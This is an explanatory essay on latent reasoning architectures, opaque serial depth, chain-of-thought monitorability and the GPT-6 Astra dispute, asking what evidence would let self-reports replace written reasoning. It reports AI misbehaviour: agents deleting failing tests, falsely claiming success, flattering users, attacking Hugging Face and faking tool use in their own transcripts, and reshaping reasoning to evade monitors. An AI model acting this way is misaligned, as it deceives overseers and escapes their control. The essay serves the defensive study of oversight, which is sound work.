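# What evidence should be required before a model's account of its silent reasoning replaces written reasoning

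## What would a developer give up by letting a model reason silently?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers usually call these steps a chain of thought, or more plainly, written reasoning. Developers read this text and run automated monitors over it to catch a model that is cheating on a task, misleading its users or otherwise breaking its instructions. Since 2024, several research groups have built models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers and write less of it down. This is called latent reasoning or, informally, when there is a great deal of it, neuralese. Overseers of such a model would have less to read and might have to ask the model afterwards what it did. How much they would lose depends on the role the text plays in the model's work.

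### The text as working memory

Nearly all leading models are transformers. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* (2025) describes how they generate text. Software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a fixed series of layers, each of which transforms them and mixes in information from the other tokens. The model uses the final list, called the hidden state, to calculate which tokens are likely to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and starts again from the first layer.

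Everything the model computes between one token and the next has to fit into a single pass through its layers. Suppose the model has 60 layers and a problem needs 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before. The model has to stop partway and continue on a later pass. Wider layers wouldn't help, because the steps can't run in parallel.

A model can carry surprisingly little from one pass to the next. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the model keeps intermediate results in a cache, but later passes can use a result from layer 40 only in the layers above 40. The result can never go back to the bottom for another 60 layers of work. Only the chosen token does, and with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token carries 16.6 bits, according to *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*. That is about the size of one of the thousands of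 numbers in the model's internal state.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a safety paper from several rival laboratories, that if a task needs a long enough series of dependent steps, a transformer has to put some of them into its written reasoning. The written reasoning serves as working memory, like the paper someone uses for long multiplication. The paper calls this requirement the necessity to think out loud and distinguishes it from a propensity to do so. On easier tasks, a model may write down its steps out of habit, which can change.

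Korbak and colleagues concede two gaps in the argument. First, it shows that useful information must pass through the text, but not that people can understand the text, since a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to use words roughly as humans do, because the models learned from human writing. Second, the incriminating part of a plan may be short enough that a model could work it out within a single pass and write out only the long, innocent part.

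### Two routes round the bottleneck

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a design called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Instead of choosing a token, the model takes the hidden state from its last layer and uses it as the next input, in place of the numbers that would represent the next token. One special marker starts this silent mode and another ends it, after which the model writes ordinary text again. The researchers taught the method to GPT-2, a small and old model, in stages. They first trained it on worked solutions, then replaced the first written step with one or two silent "thoughts", then did the same with the second step, and so on until no written steps remained.

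On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that the team designed to require planning, Coconut got 97.0% right using 14 tokens, while written reasoning got 77.5% using 49. On grade-school mathematics Coconut did worse, with 34.1% against 42.9%, though it used 8 tokens instead of 25. Hao and colleagues attribute the success on puzzles to a silent thought's ability to hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits to one. Their control runs cast doubt on whether this explains the scores. With the same staged training, the model got 96.6% on the puzzles when blank pause tokens replaced the silent thoughts, and 95.5% when nothing replaced them. On mathematics these controls scored only 24.1% and 21.6%, so the silent thoughts did contribute something there.

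A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, still produces ordinary tokens but does more computation before each one. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but only eight layers. Two layers take the input in, four form a block that can run repeatedly, and two turn the result into the next token. On each loop, the block receives the original input along with its own previous output, which keeps the process stable. With *r* loops the effective depth is 2 + 4*r* + 2, so 32 loops give 132 layers.

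On the same kind of school mathematics, the model solved no problems with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. That comparison overstates the benefit of looping, because the model was trained with about 32 loops. A fairer comparison is with a twin model that the team trained on the same data without looping. At an early stage of training, the twin scored about 2% and the looped model scored 9% to 10%.

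The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues still chooses and prints a token at every step, but it feeds the hidden state back to the bottom layer along with the token. A version with one billion parameters roughly matched standard models trained on 1.5 times as much text, and it often wrote shorter reasoning. This may be the most awkward of the three designs for an overseer, because the transcript still looks like an ordinary chain of thought even though the hidden state also carries information from one step to the next.

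### Measuring the room for silent reasoning

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure a model's capacity for silent reasoning by its opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest computation the model can carry out without passing through a step that people can interpret, such as a written token. To find it, they break the network into elementary operations with at most two inputs each and count the longest chain between one readable point and the next. Operations that can run in parallel do not add to the count, so summing *n* numbers takes only about log₂ *n* steps, because pairs can be added at the same time. For the largest of Google's open Gemma 3 models, their upper bound is 11,662.

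The absolute figure means little by itself. The important thing is how it grows from one design to another, which the table shows without logarithmic terms.

| Design | What returns to the bottom layer | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | The chosen token | Number of layers |
| Recurrent depth | The chosen token, after the middle layers have looped | Number of layers, counting each loop |
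| Coconut | The hidden state, with no token | Layers × silent thoughts |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The token and the hidden state | Layers × length of the text |

A looped model with a few loops therefore resembles a somewhat deeper transformer. A Coconut-style model that ran for a thousand silent thoughts would have about a thousand times the opaque depth of its underlying network. Wang and colleagues point out that their design adds no depth overall while it generates text, since a standard transformer also makes one pass through its layers for every token. But in a standard transformer, only the token, which a person can read, returns to the bottom layer. Later passes also use cached results that nobody can read, but these feed only into higher layers, so a chain of unreadable steps ends at the top layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a case where opaque depth has no limit: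 a model with a lasting memory made of internal vectors, where any stored item may be the product of any amount of earlier silent work.

Opaque depth depends on which steps are judged readable, and that judgement can outweigh every other factor. For example, DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text and revises it over as many as 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at about 1.1 times that of a comparable standard model if the intermediate drafts are readable. If they are not, the depth is multiplied by roughly the number of rounds.

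*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for settling such cases. A step counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce its outputs by imitating material that humans understand, the developer has added no new kinds of output since, and nobody has altered the model to treat those outputs as another sort of data. Anyone with the design documents can apply the rule before training starts, which is a large practical advantage. The drawback is that ordinary later training never changes the measured depth, even when it makes the text illegible. Opaque serial depth measures how much room a model has to reason silently, but not how much of that room it uses.

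### Why developers want it anyway

Written reasoning is slow and costs money because every token requires a full pass through the model. Hao and colleagues note that most tokens in a chain of reasoning serve only to make the sentences fluent. Geiping and colleagues add that looped models need no specially prepared examples of reasoning, can work with a shorter context window, and may capture spatial or physical thinking that is hard to put into words. Looped models can also be smaller. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) presents Ouro, a family of looped models whose 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameter versions matched standard models with 4 and 8 billion. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the commercial appeal as more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

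Each loop is another full pass through the shared block, so the delay grows with the number of loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that with standard caching, memory use grows too. The memory problem looks solvable, since Geiping and colleagues let later loops overwrite the cached results of earlier ones and saw no loss on a conversation benchmark. The delay is harder to remove, which gives developers a self-interested reason to use few loops. They have no such reason to limit feeding the hidden state back, which adds under 1% to the computation of a pass, according to Wang and colleagues, although training such a model takes extra work.

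In April 2025, Quanta Magazine wrote that the leading companies were unlikely to rebuild their models to reason silently any time soon. By September 2026, according to Hashim, the press was reporting that OpenAI's Astra model used a limited amount of recurrent depth.

### A report given afterwards

If a model's reasoning leaves no text, an overseer can still ask for a self-report. This is the model's own statement, usually made on request, of what it was computing, aiming at or relying on. It may look exactly like written reasoning. But written reasoning feeds into the computation that follows, so on a hard task the model cannot reach its answer without it. A self-report comes after the answer, which would be the same if the report were false or if nobody had asked for one.

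Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a harmless example of a model misdescribing how it reached an answer. Researchers examined the internal workings of Anthropic's model Claude as it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel processes, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

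Written reasoning can also misdescribe what a model did. In the same work, Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of that calculation inside it. On a hard enough problem, though, a standard transformer has to put real working into its text, and nothing comparable forces it to do so in a report on its silent reasoning. Such a report may still be accurate, since the model keeps many of its earlier internal results in the cache and could draw on them.

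For example, a question might ask which family of elements includes the one whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Answering it takes three steps. Tesla was born in July 1856 and died in January 1943, so he was 86. Element 86 is radon, which is a noble gas.

Suppose a model works in writing and produces three lines: 1943 minus 1856 is 87; element 87 is francium; francium is an alkali metal. The answer is wrong, and a reader can trace the error to the first line, where the model subtracted the years and ignored the birthday. The reader can also check whether that line mattered by changing 87 to 86 and letting the model continue. If it now arrives at radon, it was using the written number to reach its answer.

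A model that reasons silently gives only the answer, "alkali metal". A reader who knows some chemistry can tell that something failed, but not which of the three steps. Asked to explain, the model might solve the problem again, get 86 and radon this time, and report that it had mistaken radon for an alkali metal. This would sound candid because the model admits a mistake, but it would identify the wrong step. A developer who believed it would try to correct the model's chemistry when the error was in the dates.

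A correct answer can hide more than a wrong one about how the model reached it. Suppose a model is asked what kind of element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and it copies "noble gas" from an answer key left in a file it can open. Written reasoning may well mention the key, though it doesn't have to, since copying takes no long calculation. A model that reasoned silently can, when asked, report that Tesla died at 86, that element 86 is radon, and that radon is a noble gas. All of this is true, but it doesn't describe what the model did, and the report contains no error that would alert a reader.

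Models can already answer some short multi-step questions without writing anything. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-step factual questions correctly with no written working, and *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes Astra as much better at such questions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Written steps are therefore not strictly necessary for problems of this size. Silent designs change how large a problem can get before a model has to write out its steps.

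Sometimes an investigator can check a silent step without asking the model. When Claude named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Anthropic found an internal representation of Texas and replaced it with California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. But this took hours of skilled work on prompts of a few dozen words, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

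When the first reports about Astra came out in September 2026, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, wrote that investigating a misbehaving model would be nearly impossible because people would have to "trust the AI to self report what it was thinking about". Larsen was less worried about Astra itself after OpenAI's chief scientist said that its depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. The worry still applies to any developer who goes further, because that developer would be replacing written reasoning with self-reports. Someone would have to decide how often those reports must be right, and on what kinds of question, before accepting them.

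## What did the 2025 cross-lab paper ask developers to do first?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* is the closest AI developers have come to a shared position on that decision. Korbak and colleagues published it on 15 July 2025 and revised it that December. Its 41 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and independent safety groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Four other well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, endorsed it. The authors signed as individuals, so the paper doesn't bind any company.

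Korbak and colleagues first asked developers to build tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing and whether it is misbehaving. Developers would then publish the scores and act on them. Korbak and colleagues describe the understanding of the subject as "still in its infancy", and much of the paper consists of questions they couldn't yet answer.

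### Necessity and propensity

Older language models could already reason step by step when asked, but developers had trained them to make everything they wrote look helpful and harmless, including their reasoning. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer rather than the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intention to cheat. Monitors have caught models writing "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", and one model explained that it was transferring money because a website had told it to.

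How far overseers can rely on written reasoning depends on why the model wrote it. Suppose an agent tries to copy itself to an outside server without anyone noticing. It has to find out what the company logs, choose a route, time the transfer and cover its tracks. If that takes too many steps for a single pass, the agent has to think out loud, and some of the planning will appear in the text even if the model would otherwise leave it out. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its program appear to work doesn't need to plan. If it writes "I'll just delete the test", it does so from propensity rather than necessity, and it might stop if it learned that people were reading, or if its developer had penalised long reasoning during training.

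Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning or only does so out of habit matters most when a monitor finds nothing. A transcript with no trace of a plan is evidence that there was no plan if the model would have needed written steps to make one, but it is much weaker evidence if the model could have managed without writing. Korbak and colleagues warn against "a false sense of safety" in the second case. They also concede that nobody knows how many of the catches so far happened because the model needed to write its reasoning and how many because it did so out of habit, since existing tests don't separate the two.

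The 2025 cross-lab paper also leaves open whether the worst harms require long reasoning. It considers this likely for escape and sabotage, which involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But as people give AI systems higher-stakes work, a single action that needs no reasoning could do serious damage, and monitoring the reasoning would not catch it.

A design that reasons silently weakens the necessity of writing reasoning out but may leave the propensity to do so intact. A self-report depends only on propensity, so replacing written reasoning with self-reports would mean relying on a habit instead of a constraint that comes from how the model is built.

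### Four ways to lose readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues describe four developments that could make reasoning unreadable. The first is more reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that turns a language model into a reasoning model. When a model is rewarded only for right answers, nothing in the training keeps its reasoning in ordinary English, and in earlier experiments some models trained this way drifted away from it. Another is that developers may start grading the reasoning itself, perhaps to shorten it or to remove offensive content. The model may then learn to write reasoning that scores well but reflects its decisions less faithfully.

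Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning by accident. The same parameters usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too. Even careful monitoring carries some risk. If a team reads the reasoning to find ways the model can cheat on its training tasks, and fixes each one it finds, the cheating that remains in later training runs will tend to be the kind that doesn't show in the text.

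The remaining threat is new architectures. Korbak and colleagues cite the papers on Coconut and on recurrent depth, and warn that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. Developers may not know how scaling up training has affected a model's reasoning until someone measures it, but they know before training begins that a silent design will leave less to read. It is therefore reasonable to expect them to explain the choice of a silent design in advance.

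The paper allows that some such designs may be worse than others. It calls for research on how much each one reduces the visibility of a model's reasoning, and on hybrids that do some reasoning silently and keep the rest visible.

### Measure, publish, decide

The first of the paper's three recommendations is that developers and outside researchers should work towards standard tests of monitorability. Korbak and colleagues suggest having a second model judge how clear the reasoning is, measuring how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and altering the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. The most direct test they suggest is to give a model opportunities to misbehave and count how often a monitor catches it.

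Once credible tests exist, developers should run them periodically and publish the results, along with the methods and their limitations, in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. They should weigh the scores alongside other evidence about capability and safety when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

For example, if monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. If grading the reasoning made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor, a developer might accept the loss. A developer with a new architecture that lacks readable reasoning might consider whether to proceed, and document the decision in the system card if it deploys the model.

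The architecture example makes readable reasoning the default, since only developers who give it up have a decision to explain. But it is very weak as a rule, because developers "might consider" the question and any documented reason, even a bad one, would satisfy the wording. It also applies only to models that a company deploys with a system card, so a developer could use a silently reasoning model for its own research for months before having anything to document.

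In the grading example, the authors accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large improvement in the model's behaviour, so both sides of the trade concern safety. Latent reasoning is usually attractive for other reasons, such as speed and cost, and the paper contains no example in which those justify a loss of monitorability. But the authors also warn that a firm commitment to preserve written reasoning in its current form could rule out training methods that would do more for safety.

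### No standard for a replacement

Korbak and colleagues write that it is "unclear what level of monitorability is sufficient" for safety in any given area of use. They also explain why a single accuracy figure wouldn't be enough to decide this. Frequent false alarms may be acceptable where the model can easily try again, and a monitor that does well on ordinary runs may fail against a model or human attacker trying to evade it. They therefore suggest that testers play the attacker.

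The paper sets no standard for a substitute for written reasoning. It comes closest to discussing self-reports in a list of ideas for better monitors, where it suggests letting a monitor "interrogate the agent by asking it questions". This monitor could still check the answers against the agent's written reasoning. If the developer removed that reasoning, the monitor could check the answers only against the agent's actions, which often fit several explanations.

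Korbak and colleagues say that every form of oversight misses something, so they want several layers, which they hope will not all fail in the same cases. They recommend monitoring written reasoning only as an addition to other safety research. The closing pages do not return to self-reports, but a self-report looks like a poor extra layer by this standard, because it comes from the model under suspicion. If the model has a reason to hide something while it works, it probably has the same reason when asked about it later.

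### The industry's own version

Developers acted on the first recommendation fairly quickly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests in December 2025, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code the following April. In a talk about the paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss the subject in their system cards.

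The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, took the next step on architecture. Its *Issue Brief* (2026), dated 27 January, recommends that developers publish monitorability tests, avoid training the reasoning to "look nice", and use monitorability scores to guide their choices of algorithms, data and architecture. It also recommends that they prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". According to the brief, these methods, which work out what a model is doing from its internal numbers, cannot yet provide that much insight.

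This goes further than the 2025 paper because it says which way a developer should lean and names a condition for changing course. The condition also bears directly on self-reports, because it concerns a method people use to examine the model, and the brief doesn't mention the model's own account as an alternative. However, the brief gives no way to measure "similar levels of insight". The norm applies only "all else equal", and the Frontier Model Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. Its example of a change to reject is one that would make a model slightly more capable and its reasoning much less legible. The brief doesn't discuss the harder case of a large gain in capability for a modest loss of legibility.

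### The dispute over Astra

That harder case may have arrived on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance and would also make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on the episode, quotes further passages from the report. According to these passages, the effect was not necessarily a significant issue in Astra, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were concerned about developers who might "adopt and supercharge" the method. The passages also note that OpenAI researchers had signed the 2025 paper, which cited the research behind a similar technique as a threat.

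The first reactions were severe. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the paper's authors, wrote that the development "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accused the company of apparently violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

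Part of the alarm came from an incident in July, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, and Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, said that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined it. Some of the agents had tampered with their own transcripts by faking the use of software tools. Greenblatt argued that agents able to reason at length in silence could have built an elaborate false story this way without any sign of it in their written reasoning.

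Adler's "redline" is hard to find in writing. The 2025 paper asks developers to consider a new architecture and document the choice, and the Frontier Model Forum's brief states a preference that other considerations can override. Neither document forbids recurrent depth. Many safety researchers evidently believed the industry had a firmer understanding, and Hashim reports that some saw any step away from monitorability, however small, as "crossing the Rubicon".

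Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another author of the paper, replied on social media about four hours after the story appeared. Pachocki wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and acknowledged that monitorability was getting worse, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to the post.

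If GPT-4 had 100 layers, to take a round number, a model within the limit could have 100 layers and run 50 of them three times, for an effective depth of 200. Geiping and colleagues' looped research model stretched 8 layers to 132. A model twice as deep as GPT-4 would still have to write out much of its reasoning on a hard problem. But Pachocki gave only the ratio in the post, not GPT-4's depth, the number of loops in Astra, or any limit on future models.

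Several critics relented, including Thomas Larsen. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers. Korbak, who had joined OpenAI since writing the paper, said that it would be one of the darkest days of the current era when a leading laboratory trained a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model, but that this had not happened.

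They had changed their minds about Astra but still worried about where the technique could lead. Kokotajlo still called it a worrying direction and urged Pachocki to help set up an industry-wide standard, while Nanda thought the risk of a slippery slope "super bad". Greenblatt had already noted in his first post that the recurrence seemed limited, and he was mainly concerned about what would follow. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, explained that a looped model might be more worrying than an ordinary model of the same depth because a company that has learned to train with loops could add many more. One commenter, xuan, responded to the general alarm by arguing that problems in training make something like a hundred loops per token unlikely. That may be right in the near term, but engineers at several companies now have a commercial reason to solve those problems.

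Joshua Achiam of OpenAI disagreed that readable reasoning should be the default. He argued that it was always going to be too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop, and that safety plans that depend on it are bound to fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that the eventual failure of a useful method is no reason to break it early, when nothing is ready to replace it. Achiam's prediction could well come true, and the 2025 paper allows for it. It is a reason to develop other methods, but it doesn't show that any existing method, including self-reports, is good enough now.

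### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI did well on the 2025 paper's request for published test results. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. It breaks them down by task, explains the scoring and reports faults in some of the tests. It also includes findings from the UK's AI Security Institute. The main result was unflattering to OpenAI, because it showed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

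The card gives much less detail about architecture. Its section on data and training describes varied data and reinforcement learning, but not the design of the network. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports the decline in monitorability but doesn't mention architecture either. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised more details in the future. Three months later, on 5 December, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

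OpenAI has a fair defence based on the request's wording. The paper's example concerns an architecture "that does not have monitorable CoT", and Astra doesn't fit that description if its depth is as low as Pachocki says. But this lets the developer decide privately whether the request applies to its design. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's decision from an anonymous source and a social media post, even though its chief scientist had co-written the request. As Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the European Union's code of practice makes a similar request, but has developers report to a regulator.

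The omission would matter less if architecture had no effect on the results. Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in the model's intelligence and ruled out both architecture and direct training on the reasoning. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes from *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) listed other causes: models now mix their reasoning with communication and tool use, control their own reasoning better, and can do more without writing. Mowshowitz accepted that capability explains much of the decline but thought the decline was too steep for capability to be the only cause.

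In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki also co-authored, reported that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without written text. This is compatible with a small effect in Astra, but it means readers of a system card need to know something about the architecture to understand why a monitorability score has changed.

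Achiam objected to disclosure itself because publishing the technical methods behind leading models helps others copy them. This is a real drawback, and publishing the methods for recurrent depth would spread the technique that worries safety researchers. Pachocki's post suggests a way to avoid this, because it gave the figure most relevant to safety without giving instructions. A system card could state a model's opaque serial depth and the maximum depth the developer will allow in later models.

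OpenAI did follow the advice to use the scores in deciding on deployment, at least in form. It weighed Astra's lower monitorability against other tests in which the model behaved better than its predecessor, and released it. For later models, the company wrote in the card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out that the company didn't say how it would define the limit. The card also lets OpenAI go past the limit if it has "new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", that is, to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations outside its training. OpenAI has therefore said publicly that other evidence could one day make up for lost readability, but it hasn't said what that evidence would have to be.

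## How well does written reasoning work today, and how much do silent designs lose?

Evidence for a model's account of its silent reasoning would have to be compared with what written reasoning contributes now. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed published measurements of that contribution, from tests the company announced that December.

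Guan and colleagues ask whether a monitor can use a model's text to predict something about its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. They don't ask whether the text records everything the model computed, which nobody can check at present. When they released the datasets, they gave the example of a model that leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4 while doing long multiplication. The text is incomplete, but a reader who knows that fact can follow it. The same standard is fair to self-reports, which wouldn't have to describe every step as long as they let an overseer tell whether the model had misbehaved.

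### Tests with a known answer

To tell whether a monitor is right, testers need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what the model was doing. OpenAI's suite of 13 evaluations across 24 environments provides it in three ways.

Intervention tests change one thing in a prompt and compare the results. In one test, a model diagnoses patients from their case notes, with and without the patient's own opinion of what is wrong. If including the opinion makes a diagnosis more common, it must have influenced some of the answers, and a monitor should find signs of this in the text. The testers tell the monitor that every prompt contained the opinion, though only half did, so the monitor has to detect the difference from the model's output alone. Other intervention tests check whether a model judges a quarrel more kindly when the user is involved in it, or changes its financial advice because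 of the user's gender.

Process tests use problems with only a few known solution methods. For a question about the speed of a short-lived particle, physicists listed three valid methods, each relying on particular theorems. The answer is hard to guess, so a model that gets it right has almost certainly used one of the three, and the monitor has to find evidence of that method.

In outcome-property tests, the result shows what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes the task's tests anyway, the model must have tampered with something. In some outcome-property tests, researchers also instruct an agent to sabotage a codebase while it does ordinary work, and hide that instruction from the monitor.

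### The monitorability score

Guan and colleagues multiply two rates to get one score. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone, or one minus the false-alarm rate. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 95% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Flagging cases by coin flip scores 0.25, and flagging every case scores zero.

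Plain accuracy would be misleading. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate but useless. Models also cheat at different rates, so their accuracy figures could differ even if their reasoning were equally revealing. The product of the two rates avoids both problems.

Some tests overstate how well the monitor performs. Process tests assume there are no false alarms because testers can't clearly identify the cases where an alarm would be false. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to apply the right theorem, since it may have made an arithmetic slip. Intervention tests overstate performance because testers can't tell exactly which answers the intervention changed. Suppose a model guesses at random on four-choice questions and picks a particular option 25% of the time. With a hint pointing to that option, it follows the hint 80% of the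 time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the option in 85% of runs. The testers see a rise of 60 points and can be sure only that the hint explains 60 of every 85 matching answers, when it actually explains 80. A monitor that correctly flags 60 gets a perfect recall score even though it misses a quarter of the answers that depended on the hint.

### With and without the reasoning

Guan and colleagues showed the monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, only the tested models' reasoning, only their actions and final answers, or everything. Its scores were middling with actions and answers alone, much better with reasoning alone, and generally best with everything.

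Guan and colleagues describe the actions-only view as a baseline for what overseers would have left if they lost written reasoning, "e.g. with neuralese models". OpenAI generally uses the full view, which includes written reasoning. A self-report would therefore have to make up the difference between the two views by adding to what the actions already show. A high score for reports combined with actions might not show that it does, because the score could come mostly from the actions.

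METR (2026) measured this difference in early experiments where agents tried to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Monitors that could read GPT-5's reasoning caught it over 50 percentage points more often than monitors that could not. The effect was much smaller for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which may have left out the parts that revealed the side task, and monitors already caught Sonnet very often from its actions alone. Written reasoning is most useful when the actions look innocent, so a self-report would have to be judged on those same cases.

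METR also found that when monitors couldn't see the reasoning, an agent's chance of completing the side task undetected seemed to depend on its time horizon relative to the monitor's. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. Overseers who rely on actions alone may therefore need monitors roughly as capable as the agents they watch. Guan and colleagues' results suggest that written reasoning eases this problem, because giving monitors more computing time raised their scores faster when they could read the reasoning.

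Written reasoning already fails to reveal some misbehaviour. In most of the tests for cheating and sabotage, the only cases Guan and colleagues found that the monitor had missed seemed to be mislabelled. The exception was a set of tasks that the model couldn't finish because its tools were broken or information was missing. Some models claimed success and left no sign of the lie in their reasoning, probably because such a lie takes no planning. Monitors also did very poorly at detecting when a model sided with a user in a quarrel to flatter them.

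False alarms also lowered several of the scores, partly because monitors flagged failed sabotage attempts that were labeled innocent. Guan and colleagues hadn't tuned the monitors on ordinary traffic, where they expect fewer false alarms.

In one experiment, OpenAI researchers asked models about their own behavior after they had answered, with follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Each model wrote more reasoning and then a reply. Showing the monitor this new reasoning improved its scores, especially when the model had written little the first time. Showing it only the reply helped less. OpenAI concluded that models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user" but reveal more in their reasoning. These preliminary results came from four OpenAI models, all of which could still see their original reasoning when they replied. A model that had reasoned silently would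 have no such text to consult.

### Working out what happened at Hugging Face

Monitoring can stop an agent while it is working, but after an incident, overseers also need to find out what happened. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats both as part of oversight and cites METR's inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face.

That inquiry relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to explain the behaviour of about 700 agents that joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how their evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Knowing the motive matters for preventing another attack, and a record of actions might not have shown it, because an agent looking for the scoring rules could break into the same systems as one looking for an answer key.

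An inquiry also uses written reasoning differently from a test. Investigators don't know in advance what they are looking for, so they can't rely on a detector trained to recognise one type of misbehaviour. If the agents had reasoned silently, the investigators could have questioned them only about points someone had thought to raise.

### The decline in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor, but discussed how monitoring might fail in future if models deliberately reshaped that reasoning. Six months later, Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of how well a model can control its written reasoning, up from 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast.

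Astra's scores on the standard monitorability tests fell too. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information. The reasoning is often shorter, and it omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring written reasoning was a core part of the company's safety strategy and had "no good substitute now".

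OpenAI's findings came largely from tests in which the researchers had told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI also saw no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that it could evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. These limits make the result less alarming for everyday use. But overseers monitor a model partly because they aren't sure of its intentions, so they need to know what it could hide if it tried.

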